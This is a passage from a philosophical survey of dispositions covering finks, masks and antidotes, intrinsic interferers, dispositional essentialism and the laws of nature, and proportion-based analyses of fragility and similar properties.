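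Bird's further objection applies even to a complete list. Suppose we define a poison as something disposed to kill when no antidote to any poison is present. Someone takes a large dose of dimercaprol, an antidote to some other poisons, and then a cobra bites him. Dimercaprol has no effect on the venom, which attacks the nerves, and he dies. We want to explain his death by saying that the venom was poisonous, but we cannot do so on the new definition, because an antidote was present and so the stimulus in the definition never occurred.

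A defender can answer that the list should contain only antidotes to the poison in question, as the word "its" in Lewis's phrase "without its antidote" requires. But different poisons then need different lists, and the defender has to explain what all the lists have in common. The natural explanation is that each list contains whatever stops the poison from killing as it is disposed to, and this mentions the disposition that the analysis was supposed to explain.

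Other general descriptions avoid the circle but give wrong results. Stephen Mumford proposed in 1998 that the conditional should concern ideal conditions. Turyn reports Manley and Wasserman's objection that a piece of paper would break if dropped in conditions ideal for breaking it, though paper is not fragile. Specifying normal conditions also fails. In a warehouse where every glass is normally kept in a padded box, a glass dropped in normal conditions would not break, but it is still fragile.

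### Replies to the dilemma

Mellor (2000), in *The semantics and ontology of dispositions*, replaces the simple conditionals with "reduction sentences", a term from Rudolf Carnap. Carnap's reduction sentence for solubility was that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Such a sentence connects the disposition with the response only during the test. This handles the electro-fink on its reverse cycle, because the touched wire is dead and no current flows, so the sentence holds. But masks are still a problem for Carnap's form, because the packed cup is fragile throughout the test and does not break. The reduction sentence would count the cup as not fragile unless the stimulus excludes packing, and excluding every possible mask brings back the dilemma.

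Jesse Steinberg, whom Turyn lists among the defenders of a qualified conditional, argued in 2010 for keeping the ceteris paribus clause, so that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it would respond to it, other things being equal. People use such clauses successfully without being able to list the exceptions, so the lack of a list doesn't make the clause empty. But the warehouse case shows that "equal" cannot mean whatever conditions are usual where the glass is. If it means whatever conditions allow the disposition to manifest, the account may be true and even useful, but it does not explain dispositions in other terms.

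Choi responds by keeping the conditional unchanged and, as with finks, building the exclusion of interferers into the meaning of "fragile". The dish near the Hater is then disposed to break when struck, but it isn't fragile, because it would not break if the Hater were away. This one device covers every case, whereas Lewis needs a separate one for almost every kind of interferer. If Choi can't say which interferers "fragile" excludes, that weakens his definition of "fragile" but not his claim that being disposed to respond is the same as being such that one would respond. The packed cup shows the drawback of his view more plainly than the sorcerer did. The view implies that packing a cup takes away its disposition to break when struck, but most people would say that packing a cup doesn't change its dispositions.

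Schlosser tries to keep Lewis's causal basis and describe the exclusion without mentioning the disposition. He asks what would happen if the basis, the stimulus and the response were "otherwise independent", meaning that the only dependence among them was that the stimulus and the basis would interact to bring about the response directly. Suppose that a sorcerer would coat a glass with a protective layer if anything struck it. The blow would affect the breaking by a second route, through the sorcerer. In the nearest situations without such a route, he does not intervene and the glass breaks. The same condition excludes the Hater's intervention.

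This works when the blow sets off the interference, but it is less clear that it works for packing already inside the cup, which does not depend on the blow. Schlosser thinks his condition also excludes masks that are present by coincidence, since they too would prevent the response. But he allows the response to depend on background conditions, as burning depends on oxygen. The absence of packing could be one of those conditions, and then the packed cup would meet the independence requirement and still not break. So Schlosser needs a way to tell a mask from a missing background condition.

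### What makes something a mask

On Turyn's definition, something masks a thing's disposition to respond to a stimulus in certain circumstances if it is present and helps cause the thing to respond less than it otherwise would. The comparison assumes that the thing keeps the property underlying the disposition, which excludes finks, and that the mask stays in place until the process is over.

A mask can make a disposition manifest itself less often or to a lesser degree. Suppose a glass would break in 50 per cent of falls in an ordinary kitchen, but in 20 per cent if it were surrounded by bubble wrap. The wrap is a mask even if the glass breaks anyway or is never dropped. The wrap would also be a mask if the glass broke just as often but chipped instead of shattering. An unwrapped glass that survives by luck has no mask, because nothing present made it less likely to break.

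The definition also covers cases where the interferer does not yet exist. In Bird's example, a sorcerer would protect a glass if it fell by sending out a shockwave to cancel the impact. Before the fall there is no shockwave, so it cannot yet be masking anything. Turyn answers that the sorcerer's presence is the mask, since the glass would break less with him there than without him.

Turyn suggests that a conditional analysis could use this definition to exclude masks without circularity or an endless list. The definition replaces the list, but it refers to the property in virtue of which the thing is disposed to respond, so an analysis of dispositions that relied on it would still be circular. One could remove the explicit mention of the disposition by borrowing Lewis's wording and referring to some intrinsic property that would help cause the response.

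Much would then depend on how the circumstances are specified. A sealed bag of crisps survives a squeeze partly because the air outside presses on it, and the same squeeze in a near-vacuum might burst it. Nobody would say that the atmosphere masks the bag's disposition to burst when squeezed. We count the air as part of the ordinary circumstances and bubble wrap as an addition to them. Johnston describes a mask as something outside both the thing and the circumstances of manifestation, which relies on the same division, and neither definition specifies where that division lies.

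When we know how a particular thing works, the division is often easy to draw. Johnston's packing company knew the three stages of breaking and could see that a support would interrupt the second. Bird says more generally that we must know a disposition's mechanism to identify all its antidotes, and he warns that even then there may be a great many ways to interrupt that mechanism.

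## Whether a thing can carry its own interferer

In most of the cases so far, the interferer is separate from the thing that has the disposition. The sorcerer stands near the glass, and someone could move the packing to a different cup. Philosophers disagree about cases where the interferer is one of the thing's own intrinsic properties. Some say the thing has the disposition together with something that removes or blocks it, while others say it lacks the disposition.

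The dispute grew out of an attempt to distinguish dispositions from properties such as shape, which philosophers call categorical. The traditional proposal was that only dispositions imply conditionals about what would happen. D. H. Mellor objected in 1974 that shape implies them too, because if something is triangular, anyone who correctly counted its corners would get three. Sungho Choi answered in 2005 with a trick triangle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. It has an intrinsic property that would turn it into a rectangle as soon as someone started counting its corners. The count would be four, even though the object was a triangle before the counting started. Limiting Mellor's conditional to standard conditions does not rule out this counterexample, because standard conditions concern the triangle's surroundings and the interfering property is intrinsic to the triangle.

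Choi then considers a glass of the same kind. It has the weak microstructure of ordinary glass, but also an intrinsic property that would remove this microstructure if anything struck it. Choi says this glass is not fragile. That fits his account of fragility, which excludes only interferers outside the thing. Even with none of those present, the glass would survive being struck.

Handfield generalises from this pair of cases in *Unfinkable dispositions*. He claims that categorical properties can have intrinsic finks but dispositions cannot, and he says the same about masks. He thinks this holds even for extrinsic dispositions, such as vulnerability. Suppose a soldier has no armour, but a sorcerer has enchanted him so that he would grow scales before any blow landed. Handfield finds it obvious that the soldier is no longer vulnerable.

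His explanation is that the two kinds of word describe different amounts of a thing. "Triangular" describes only an object's geometry, so a trick in the material is not part of what makes it triangular. "Fragile" describes the object's whole intrinsic state and what that state would lead to. Anything built into the glass therefore helps determine whether it is fragile, and so cannot interfere with a fragility it already has.

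### The shy chameleon

Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that is green in the dark. It senses when someone is about to see it and instantly blushes red. If being green is a disposition to look green to viewers, the chameleon has this disposition in the dark, even though its own shyness would remove the disposition before anyone saw the chameleon. Randolph Clarke later pointed out that the case is an argument about intrinsic finks, though Johnston did not offer it as one.

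Someone who agrees with Handfield can reply that greenness is categorical. The chameleon would then be like the trick triangle, and its being green in the dark would not show that it is disposed to look green. Handfield himself argues this way about an object with a built-in jet engine that switches on whenever someone weighs it. The scale would give the wrong reading, but the object's weight seems not to have changed. He concludes that weight, in the ordinary sense, is categorical.

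This reply makes Handfield's thesis hard to test, because whenever a property that seems dispositional turns out to be compatible with a built-in interferer, he can reclassify it as categorical. He needs an independent way to tell the two kinds of property apart, which the thesis was supposed to provide.

### Arguments from similar cases

Clarke's main argument compares built-in interferers with outside ones. Suppose a strong man acquires an intrinsic property that would drain his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. He has the same muscles as other strong people, and the property does exactly what a sorcerer watching him might do. If he would still be strong with the sorcerer watching, Clarke sees no reason to deny that he is strong with the property.

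Lewis had already accepted the possibility in *Finkish Dispositions*. A glass might have one intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break, and another that, together with the blow, would remove the first. On his reformed analysis, the glass then has both a disposition to break when struck and a disposition not to. Lewis called this result surprising but unobjectionable. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, applies the idea to people, who can want coffee for its taste and also want to avoid it so they can sleep. She argues that having conflicting desires involves having conflicting dispositions to act.

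Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (2008), resist the comparison with outside interferers. They point out that we need to say which object has the disposition. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, boron rods and a working safety mechanism is not. Similarly, one could say that the chameleon's skin is disposed to look green but the whole animal is not.

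They also describe two people who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into her drink. Jim's body produces lactase naturally. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and that his own enzyme masks it. The example is strong because, if every built-in protection masked a disposition, healthy people would have every illness that their bodies prevent.

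### Ashwell's argument

Ashwell (2010) argues in *Superficial Dispositionalism* that Handfield and Choi's position conflicts with two claims that most people in the debate accept: that finks and masks exist, and that standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic. She targets the principle that an object lacks a disposition if one of its intrinsic properties would prevent the response. Her objection is that whether an intrinsic property would prevent the response can depend on what is outside the object.

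One of her examples is a sour fruit containing Miraculin, a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. The fruit would taste sweet to anyone who bit it, so by the principle it is not disposed to taste sour. But a bystander might have a spray that stops the protein from affecting the taster's tongue. Anyone who believes in masks should accept that this is possible, because the protein's tendency to sweeten is itself a disposition, and something outside the fruit could mask it. With the spray, the fruit would taste sour.

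The fruit is the same with or without the bystander. If the bystander must be there for the fruit to have the disposition to taste sour, the disposition is extrinsic. If the fruit has the disposition either way, the protein is an intrinsic mask. Opponents of intrinsic masks could accept that the disposition is extrinsic, but they could then no longer rely on Choi's argument from duplicates.

Choi suggests that people use two tests to decide whether a thing has a disposition. They ask whether it would give the response, and whether some exact duplicate under the same laws clearly has the disposition. The sorcerer's glass fails the first test but passes the second, because it has an unguarded duplicate. The trick glass seems to fail both, because all of its duplicates contain the trick. But the second test is reliable only if duplicates share the disposition. Clarke also showed that the tests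 can conflict. If someone stands ready to disable the trick when the glass is struck, the glass would break, so it passes the first test. All of its duplicates still contain the trick, so by Choi's reasoning it fails the second.

Opponents could instead say that the fruit is not disposed to taste sour in either situation and that the spray is a mimic. This keeps the disposition intrinsic, but it is hard to believe. The spray adds no sourness, whereas the Hater of Styrofoam breaks the dish himself and Martin's machine gives the dead wire something it lacked. The fruit would taste sour because of its own acid, as sour fruit usually does. Nor can opponents simply say that we should ignore outside interferers such as the spray. The spray removes an interferer if the fruit is disposed to taste sour and is itself an interferer if the fruit is not, so we would have to know which is true before deciding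 whether to ignore the spray.

Anthony Everett argued in 2009 that there are intrinsic mimics as well as intrinsic finks and masks, and that they undermine Choi's way of distinguishing dispositions from categorical properties. Ashwell's argument is harder to dismiss than one that relies on a single example, because it starts from premises that many of her opponents share. One can still reject intrinsic interferers, but her argument shows what one must give up to do so.

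### Aluminium, birds and bricks

Choi's main reply is that Clarke's reasoning would also give everyday objects absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the sort of microstructure that disposes other metals to rust, but when it meets oxygen it forms a dense layer of oxide that protects it. By Clarke's reasoning, aluminium is disposed to rust but masks its own disposition. Likewise, a healthy bird's weight would dispose it to fall out of the sky, and the bird would mask that disposition. Choi adds that we should trust our judgements about such familiar things more than those about strong men with magical weaknesses.

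The aluminium example is less absurd than it sounds. Rust is an oxide of iron, so aluminium could not rust even without its protective layer. The better question is whether it is disposed to corrode right through. Chemists commonly describe aluminium as a reactive metal protected by its oxide layer, which is close to saying that its disposition to corrode is masked. Tugby (2016), in *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, accepts Choi's verdict on aluminium but rejects his verdict on the bird. A flying bird has to work constantly to stay up, and Tugby thinks this shows that it is disposed to fall.

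Michael Fara's brick example is more troublesome for Clarke. A rectangular brick is not disposed to roll downhill, yet one could describe it as a sphere whose disposition to roll is masked by the material around it. Fara suggested that an intrinsic mask must be temporary, like milk that protects someone's stomach from the acid in a lemon. Choi answered with a brick that keeps switching between a rectangular and a round shape. Its rectangular shape is temporary, yet the brick is not disposed to roll while it is rectangular.

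Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, offers a different way to separate the absurd cases from the plausible ones. He argues that we have not fully specified a disposition until we say which circumstances it concerns. A metallurgist might say, without contradicting herself, that a metal rod is disposed to break when dropped in her laboratory, at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, but not in her kitchen. Similarly, a bird may be disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres, but not in the air where it normally flies.

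Kittle adds that some dispositions produce their response only some of the time. He uses this to explain an example from Clarke's childhood, when Clarke broke free in a game of American football but dropped the ball before he could score. A player might count as disposed to score if he scores on 30 per cent of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20 per cent of his runs. He can have both dispositions, and one can mask the other. But a bird that nearly always flies in given circumstances cannot also be disposed to fall nearly always in the same circumstances.

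This explains the football example well, but it seems to count against Clarke's verdict on the strong man. His weakness would defeat his strength every time he touched a heavy object, so the two dispositions conflict in the same way as the bird's. A defender of Clarke's verdict would have to say that the man's strength concerns circumstances in which his weakness does not operate.

### Suppressed or absent

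The choice between the two descriptions can affect how we judge people. Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277 and gets 456 instead of 466 because he forgot to carry. C. B. Martin and John Heil proposed in 1998 that following a rule consists in having a certain disposition. They could say that Saul made a mistake because something interfered with his disposition to add correctly. But if his poor memory means that he lacks this disposition, their account suggests that he correctly followed some other rule, for which 456 is the right answer. Similarly, Turyn's *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2026) describes a man who snaps at someone because of stress at work. Turyn says that the stress masks the man's ability to judge what he should say, and that this makes him less blameworthy.

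People who disagree about the words may still agree about how a thing works. Neither Choi's trick glass nor a rubber cup would break if struck, and Choi would call neither fragile. But the glass has a structure that, together with a blow, would cause it to break if the trick failed, and the cup has no such structure. Handfield describes his thesis as a claim about when we apply the word "dispositional", so it is compatible with this difference. Saying that a thing has a tendency but suppresses it is therefore different from saying that it lacks the tendency, if lacking it means that the causal basis is missing. If lacking it means only that the thing as a whole would not respond, both descriptions can be true of the trick glass.

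The most direct test for the basis is to remove the suppressing part. Tugby imagines a robot with enough electric charge to kill anyone who touches it, and a device that disconnects its battery at the first touch. If someone detaches the device and changes nothing else, the robot becomes deadly. Tugby concludes that it was disposed to electrocute people all along. His test requires that the object have a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition, and that the suppressor can be removed without adding anything to the rest of the object. The brick fails the first requirement, because in the ordinary sense it has no spherical part. The second excludes cases like Sydney Shoemaker's knife-shaped piece of butter, which could cut wood if it turned to steel but has no power to do so now.

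An opponent can say that the robot acquires the disposition when it loses the device. Tugby replies that the robot gains only an absence, and that absences cannot give things dispositions. Lewis would not have accepted this, because he thought that absences make a causal difference and deliberately allowed them to be part of a causal basis. Tugby's test also seems to give the wrong result for a corked bottle of wine. Removing the cork adds nothing to the bottle, and the open bottle was there all along, but few people would say that a corked bottle is disposed to spill when tipped. The test is good evidence that a basis was already present, but it does not settle what the whole object was disposed to do.

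Sometimes removing the suppressor would also change the disposition it suppresses. Ashwell notes that the protein in her fruit might have a second role, so that removing it would also make the fruit less sour. The fruit would then taste the same as one that had never been sour. An investigator would instead have to find out whether the acid that produces a sour taste is present and whether the protein stops it from having that effect.

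Handfield and Bird use a pocket calculator that shows only ten digits to discuss this kind of tracing. Its processor does the adding, and its display and memory limit the sums it can complete. An engineer could upgrade the display and memory without touching the processor, which is a reason to say that the processor carries out addition and the other parts interfere. But Handfield and Bird ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator is disposed to do, rather than the processor and its limited memory together. Brains are a harder case because the tissue that does the adding is itself disposed to decay, so no part of the brain is free of the interferer. They suggest that an evolutionary account of what brain systems are for might justify singling out one disposition, but they do not develop one.

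## The antidote problem for laws grounded in dispositions

Philosophers who believe in irreducible powers have mostly welcomed finks and antidotes, because these cases undermine attempts to replace talk of dispositions with conditionals. But some of them also want to derive the laws of nature from dispositions, and their derivation uses the kind of conditional that finks and antidotes refute.

The derivation belongs to dispositional essentialism, the view that at least some fundamental properties are by their nature dispositions, and that laws follow from those natures. Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird are among its leading defenders. Their opponents hold that a property such as charge gets its powers from the laws, so like charges might have attracted each other if the laws had been different. Essentialists answer that a property with that effect would not be charge.

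If the essentialists are right, laws are metaphysically necessary, meaning true in every possible world. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had already argued that some scientific discoveries, such as that water is H₂O, are necessary in this sense. On the essentialist view, as Lange (2004) explains it, a law about a power is a law only in worlds where that power exists. In a world without charge, Coulomb's law would be true only because nothing there could violate it, and it would not be a law.

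*The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws* (Bird 2005) illustrates the appeal of the view with two regularities. No sphere of gold has a mass of ten tonnes, and no lasting sphere of uranium-235 does either. The regularity about gold is an accident, but the one about uranium holds because a sphere that size would explode. For an essentialist, this follows from what uranium-235 is by nature disposed to do.

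### From natures to laws

Suppose that P is a property whose nature is to dispose things to give manifestation M in response to stimulus S. Corry (2010), in *Can Dispositional Essences Ground the Laws of Nature?*, sets out the derivation from Bird's book *Nature's Metaphysics* (2007). With every step in words, it runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, anything that has P is disposed to give M in response to S. (This is the nature of P.)
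2. Necessarily, anything disposed to give M in response to S would give M if it underwent S. (This is the step that uses a counterfactual conditional.)
3. So, necessarily, anything that has P would give M if it underwent S. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Necessarily, if a thing would give M if it underwent S, and it does undergo S, then it gives M. (This is part of the logic of conditionals.)
5. So, necessarily, anything that has P and undergoes S gives M. (From 3 and 4.)

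In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the conclusion is:

□∀x((Px & Sx) → Mx)

Line 2 is the half of the simple conditional analysis that goes from the disposition to the conditional. Mimics and Martin's dead wire therefore don't refute it, because in those cases the conditional is true and the disposition is missing. The packed cup and the sorcerer's glass are counterexamples, since they have the disposition although the conditional is false of them.

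Bird saw this problem before he wrote the book. His remedy is to add to line 2 the condition that finks and antidotes to the disposition are absent, and the same condition then appears in line 5. This makes the law a ceteris paribus law, which Bird counts as a gain because many scientific laws are of this kind. For example, it is a law that arsenic makes people ill, but it has exceptions, such as people who have taken an antidote or have gradually built up a tolerance. These are exactly the cases in which something interferes with arsenic's disposition, as we would expect from his theory.

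### Schrenk's objection

Ellis and Bird have also made a stronger claim, without the added condition. Bird wrote in 2007 that, necessarily, if a potency (his word for a property that is dispositional by nature) is present and receives its stimulus, "then the manifestation will occur". Schrenk sets this beside a sentence from Bird's 1998 paper on antidotes: "A causal chain can always be interfered with." His argument that the two claims conflict has four premises and a conclusion:

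- (a) A thing can have a disposition and undergo the stimulus without giving the manifestation, because an antidote may intervene.
- (b) The conditional "it would give M if it underwent S" can therefore be false of a thing that has the disposition. Believers in powers accept this, since it is their own argument against the conditional analysis.
- (c) A necessary link between stimulus and manifestation is stronger than a counterfactual one. The counterfactual concerns only the nearest situations in which the stimulus occurs, while the necessary link concerns every possible situation in which a thing has the disposition and undergoes the stimulus.
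- (d) Whatever refutes a weaker claim also refutes a stronger claim that implies it.
- (e) So having a disposition and undergoing its stimulus do not necessitate the manifestation.

The argument succeeds for antidotes, and it hardly needs the comparison of strength. A single patient saved by an antidote, even a merely possible one, makes line 5 false. Whether the argument succeeds for finks depends on timing, because a fink is a counterexample only if the disposition is still there when the stimulus arrives, as with Lewis's circuit breaker. If the sorcerer's spell worked at the instant of the blow, the glass would never be both fragile and struck, so it would not be an exception to line 5.

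Bird's two sentences conflict less directly than they seem to. The 1998 sentence comes from a discussion of dispositions that have a causal basis, such as a uranium pile's disposition to chain-react. The 2007 book is about fundamental properties, as Chakravartty (2009) points out in *Making a Metaphysics for Nature*. Bird can therefore keep both sentences if fundamental dispositions have no antidotes. Ellis elsewhere allowed an exception for "defeating conditions", which Schrenk acknowledges in a note.

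### Interference at the fundamental level

Bird argues that a fink would have no time to act on a fundamental disposition. A fink needs an interval between stimulus and manifestation during which the disposition has to last, as a glass has to stay weak while cracks spread. A fundamental disposition has no distinct causal basis in which such a process could occur. Bird argues that its state halfway through the interval would be just like its state at the end, so nothing could explain why the manifestation occurs only at the end. He concludes that the manifestation must be instantaneous or, if time is discrete, must occur at the next step.

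Corry finds this entirely convincing, while Handfield doubts that such a delay would be so mysterious. Muon decay gives Handfield's doubt some support. As far as physicists know, a muon has no parts and no internal process that counts down to its decay, yet muons last about two millionths of a second on average. Muon decay needs no stimulus, so it is not an example of a fundamental fink, but it suggests that a delay can occur without an internal clock.

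Antidotes are harder to rule out, because they can be in place long before the stimulus. Bird argues that they usually work by disrupting a mechanism at a lower level, as an antidote to a poison disrupts the poison's chemistry, and that a fundamental disposition has no lower level. If the mechanism is at the same level as the disposition, Bird would break it into steps. In a row of a hundred dominoes, the first is disposed to bring down the last, and removing the twenty-ninth prevents this. We can instead describe the row as ninety-nine dispositions, each belonging to one domino and directed at knocking over the next, and none of these can be blocked by removing a domino in between.

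Even if P and S produce M directly, some further condition might prevent them from doing so. Bird expects few such conditions and proposes including their absence in the stimulus. This proposal failed for poisons partly because poisons work in different ways, but a fundamental disposition has no variety of underlying bases. Bird admits that his argument is inconclusive and that physics will have to settle the matter, but he is optimistic because physics has come to need fewer and fewer fundamental properties and forces. Westland (2015) objects that Bird's theory does not easily explain what an antidote is or how it works, but also offers a way to repair it.

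How rare fundamental antidotes are depends on what we take the manifestation to be. If charge disposes electrons to move apart, antidotes are everywhere, as Corry points out, because gravity and other charges nearly always affect the movement. Corry thinks essentialists cannot accept this, because a disposition that hardly ever manifests cannot explain the regularities we observe, and we would have no good reason to believe in it. That conclusion is too strong if a disposition can contribute to a mixed outcome, as the charges on the two balls do, but then something must determine how the contributions combine.

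Essentialists could instead take the manifestation to be a force. Each electron then exerts a repulsive force on the other whatever else is nearby, so the disposition has no antidotes and the law is strict. But the problem returns if a force of size F is itself a disposition to give a mass m an acceleration of F/m, because other forces are antidotes to that disposition and are nearly always present. Bird suggested in a 2009 talk that a force is instead a disposition to change a body's acceleration by F/m. Corry replies that this works only when forces begin to act one after another, because two equal and opposite forces that begin to act at the same time do not change the body's acceleration.

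Essentialists can explain Newton's second law better by treating inertial mass, as Bird did in 2005, as a disposition to accelerate in response to a force. If the stimulus is the total force on the body, then anything that could alter the acceleration by pushing or pulling is already part of the stimulus and so cannot be an antidote. This does not explain the rule that the total force is the vector sum of the separate forces. It is hard to see which particle's disposition could explain that rule, and without it the strict laws about separate forces imply nothing about how bodies move.

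Even if Bird is right about the fundamental level, his theory may cover less than he hoped. Chakravartty observes that essentialists can recognise fewer laws as they retreat to more basic properties. They would have an account of the most basic physics, but perhaps not of science in general.

### Dispositions without a local basis

*Unfinkable dispositions* offers a different reason to expect laws without exceptions. It extends Handfield's claim that nothing in a disposition's basis can interfere with that disposition. He suggests that the basis of a fundamental disposition may include every property in the world, which he calls the global hypothesis. Anything that prevented the manifestation would then also remove the disposition, and so would not create an exception to the law. He thinks vulnerability may be like this. If bodyguards make a soldier completely safe, we say that he is not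 vulnerable, rather than that his vulnerability is masked.

On this hypothesis, an electron would lose its disposition to move away from another electron whenever a third particle was going to prevent the movement, even though the electron had not changed. Philosophers usually regard fundamental properties as the clearest examples of intrinsic properties, and Handfield recognises that many essentialists will dislike this result. The hypothesis also gives up the main advantage of the dispositional reading of laws, which is that a thing keeps its disposition during interference. Handfield says we certainly cannot be confident that the hypothesis is correct.

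He thinks it may be better to say that a fundamental disposition is its own basis. But this view still leaves room for interferers, since most of the world would again be outside the basis. It also does not clearly make the disposition intrinsic. Suppose that an electron is disposed to emit a photon later. If the disposition must manifest unless something interferes, then either a later photon or an interferer must accompany the electron. Handfield argues that a property requiring such company does not look intrinsic. His argument assumes that the interferer cannot be inside the electron, which Clarke and Ashwell dispute.

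### Conditions that nobody can list

Schrenk also suggests a defence for the essentialists. There are surely conditions in which fragile glasses always break and salt always dissolves, even if nobody can list them. A Humean who wants to define fragility must describe these conditions without mentioning fragility, but essentialists are not trying to define it. They can claim that, necessarily, anything that has P and undergoes S in conditions C gives M, and describe C loosely as conditions without interference.

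This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can list the interferers. But C cannot simply mean "conditions in which nothing stops the manifestation", or the law will be true by definition. Schrenk argues that a substantive C must specify what is happening everywhere from which an influence could arrive in time to prevent M. It must cover even regions that are actually empty, because the law applies to all possible worlds and in some of them those regions contain an interferer. Conditions specified this fully might never occur twice. And if Hájek is right about the glass that survives by luck, even C might not guarantee M.

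Schrenk has two further doubts about whether this is the kind of necessity that Kripke and Putnam described. First, their examples, such as water being H₂O, are timeless, while the essentialists' law connects an earlier state with a later one. Second, their examples hold whatever else is true. If electrons are necessarily negatively charged, then electrons in a magnetic field are too. But P and S may fail to produce M when an antidote is present, and C is meant to exclude such additions. Schrenk leaves open whether essentialists have obtained the necessity "surreptitiously".

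Adding an antidote cannot make the amended claim false, because C excludes antidotes and so no possible situation contains both. But P and S alone do not necessitate M, which is why some philosophers prefer to say that a disposition only tends towards its effect.

### Help from Carnap

Schrenk notices that the amended claim resembles the reduction sentences that Carnap used for words like "soluble". Carnap could not define the word as "if it is in water, it dissolves", because the conditional he used is true whenever its if-part is false. A match that burned up without ever touching water would have counted as soluble. He therefore put the test first, and the essentialists' claim can take the same form:

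□∀x((Sx & Cx) → (Px → Mx))

Necessarily, if a thing undergoes S in conditions C, then if it has P, it gives M. This is logically equivalent to the amended law. It only partly defines P, so we cannot use it to replace the term for P with other terms. Carnap saw this as a disadvantage, but it suits philosophers who think that powers are irreducible.

Carnap also allowed several reduction sentences for one term, each with its own test and response. Schrenk suggests that essentialists could do the same for non-ideal conditions. One sentence might describe how two electrons move when alone and another how they move when a third particle is nearby, and both would be necessary. Each exception to the original law would then have its own law.

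The resulting list would be endless, and its entries might have little in common. Corry raises this problem for any disposition with many different manifestations. Electrons, for example, may move apart, toward each other or in parallel, or may not accelerate. He asks why these should all be manifestations of one disposition, and how knowing some of them could help us predict the others. In mechanics, we can answer both questions with the rule for adding forces, because it lets us derive the whole list from the separate forces. The questions are much harder to answer in a science without such a rule.

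### What remains of the laws

If these replies fail, essentialists can accept that the laws they derive hold only ceteris paribus. Such laws may be empty, untestable or useless for prediction, but *Can Capacities Rescue Us From Ceteris paribus Laws?* notes that Humean theories of laws face the same difficulties. Chakravartty raises an objection specific to essentialism. Bird held that a property's relations to other properties are part of its nature and "cannot fail to hold". With a ceteris paribus clause, the law as a whole may be necessary, but the relation between P, S and M holds only in some circumstances.

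Alternatively, essentialists can stop at line 1 of the derivation. Necessarily, anything that has P is disposed to give M in response to S. Antidotes leave this disposition in place, so they are not exceptions, and Schrenk's argument does not affect this more modest essentialism. Salt could be necessarily soluble even if salt in water does not necessarily dissolve. Laws would then be about which dispositions things have, and would not by themselves imply anything about what happens.

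But stopping there gives up part of the explanation that made essentialism attractive. Bird wanted the nature of uranium-235 to explain why no ten-tonne sphere of it lasts. Line 1 implies only that such a sphere would be disposed to explode. To conclude that it would explode, we also need to know that nothing would interfere with the chain reaction, which depends on the sphere's surroundings as well as the nature of uranium.

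## Defining dispositions by proportions of cases or by possibility

Conditional analyses test a disposition only in the nearest situations where the stimulus occurs, so packing or a sorcerer can make them give the wrong answer. Manley and Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, propose looking at a wide range of settings instead:

x is disposed to give response M in condition C if and only if x would give M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

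A C-case is a fully specific way for C to occur, including everything that could causally affect the response. If C is a fall, a C-case specifies the height, the angle, the kind of floor and whether there is any padding. The analysis still uses conditionals, but it links each disposition to many of them, one for each C-case.

The cases do not have to resemble the thing's actual surroundings, so a packed cup and its unpacked duplicate face the same range of possible blows and break in the same proportion of them. The sorcerer's glass survives the blows the sorcerer sees but breaks in many other cases. Martin's dead wire conducts only in the few cases that include his machine, and the styrofoam dish breaks only in the few that include someone like the Hater. The block with one weak corner also breaks in too few cases to be fragile, even if it now sits where it would land on that corner.

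The analysis also explains differences of degree. On this analysis, a champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler because it would break in more cases. A conditional doesn't capture this difference, because it is simply true or false. The threshold for calling something fragile at all can vary with context. Manley and Wasserman first wrote "most" cases, but changed it to a "suitable proportion" because of people like Fred, who becomes violent on about a third of evenings. We would still naturally say that Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening.

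### Weighing the cases

Suppose there are 1,000 ways of striking a certain glass, and each counts equally. In 50 of them the glass is in a padded box, and it never breaks. In the other 950 it is unpacked, and it breaks in 760, or 80 per cent. Overall, it breaks in 76 per cent of cases. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile thing breaks in at least 70 per cent of falls. If the same threshold applies to blows, this glass is fragile, even if it is in a padded box now.

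Now suppose that packed cases make up 90 per cent of the total weight. The glass behaves just as before in each kind of case, so the proportion is:

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.08

The figure has dropped from 76 per cent to 8 per cent, although the glass has not changed. The analysis therefore needs a measure, which is a rule for how much each set of cases counts, and a reason for choosing that measure over others.

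The proportion could be based on actual frequencies, but then every glass would become less fragile if people bought more padded boxes. Giving more weight to cases that resemble the glass's actual situation would bring back the problem of the packed cup. The proportion would be different again if someone chose the blows in order to break the glass or to spare it.

Comparisons between things are sometimes safer. A tumbler that breaks in 20 per cent of unpacked cases scores 19 per cent on the first weighting and 2 per cent on the second, so the glass scores four times as high either way. But the order can change if two things have different weaknesses, as in this invented example:

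| | Breaks when knocked | Breaks when dropped | Knocks and drops count equally | Drops count three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall glass | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Wide glass | 30% | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |

The tall glass is more fragile on the first weighting and the wide glass on the second.

Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) gives a realistic case in which something nearly always interferes. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, which is why engineers fit a heat sink and fans. Anyone able to build such a processor would foresee the problem, so in nearly all the possible cases where the processor works hard, something cools it and it does not overheat. Kroll concludes that the processor has the disposition but fails the proportion test.

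Defenders could answer that cases without a fan should count for more. Troy Cross objected to this kind of move in 2012, saying that if some cases count for more than others, it is hard to see how the analysis improves on an appeal to normal conditions. Defenders could instead accept a very low proportion as suitable for processors. A low-power chip that stays cool without a fan would still score lower than Kroll's processor, so the analysis could at least rank the two correctly.

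### Infinitely many cases

In the example of 1,000 blows, the cases could be counted, but a glass can fall from any height in a continuous range. Each height between one and two metres can be paired with exactly one height between two and a hundred, with none left over. The two ranges therefore contain equally many heights, and counting cannot show that one set of falls is larger than the other.

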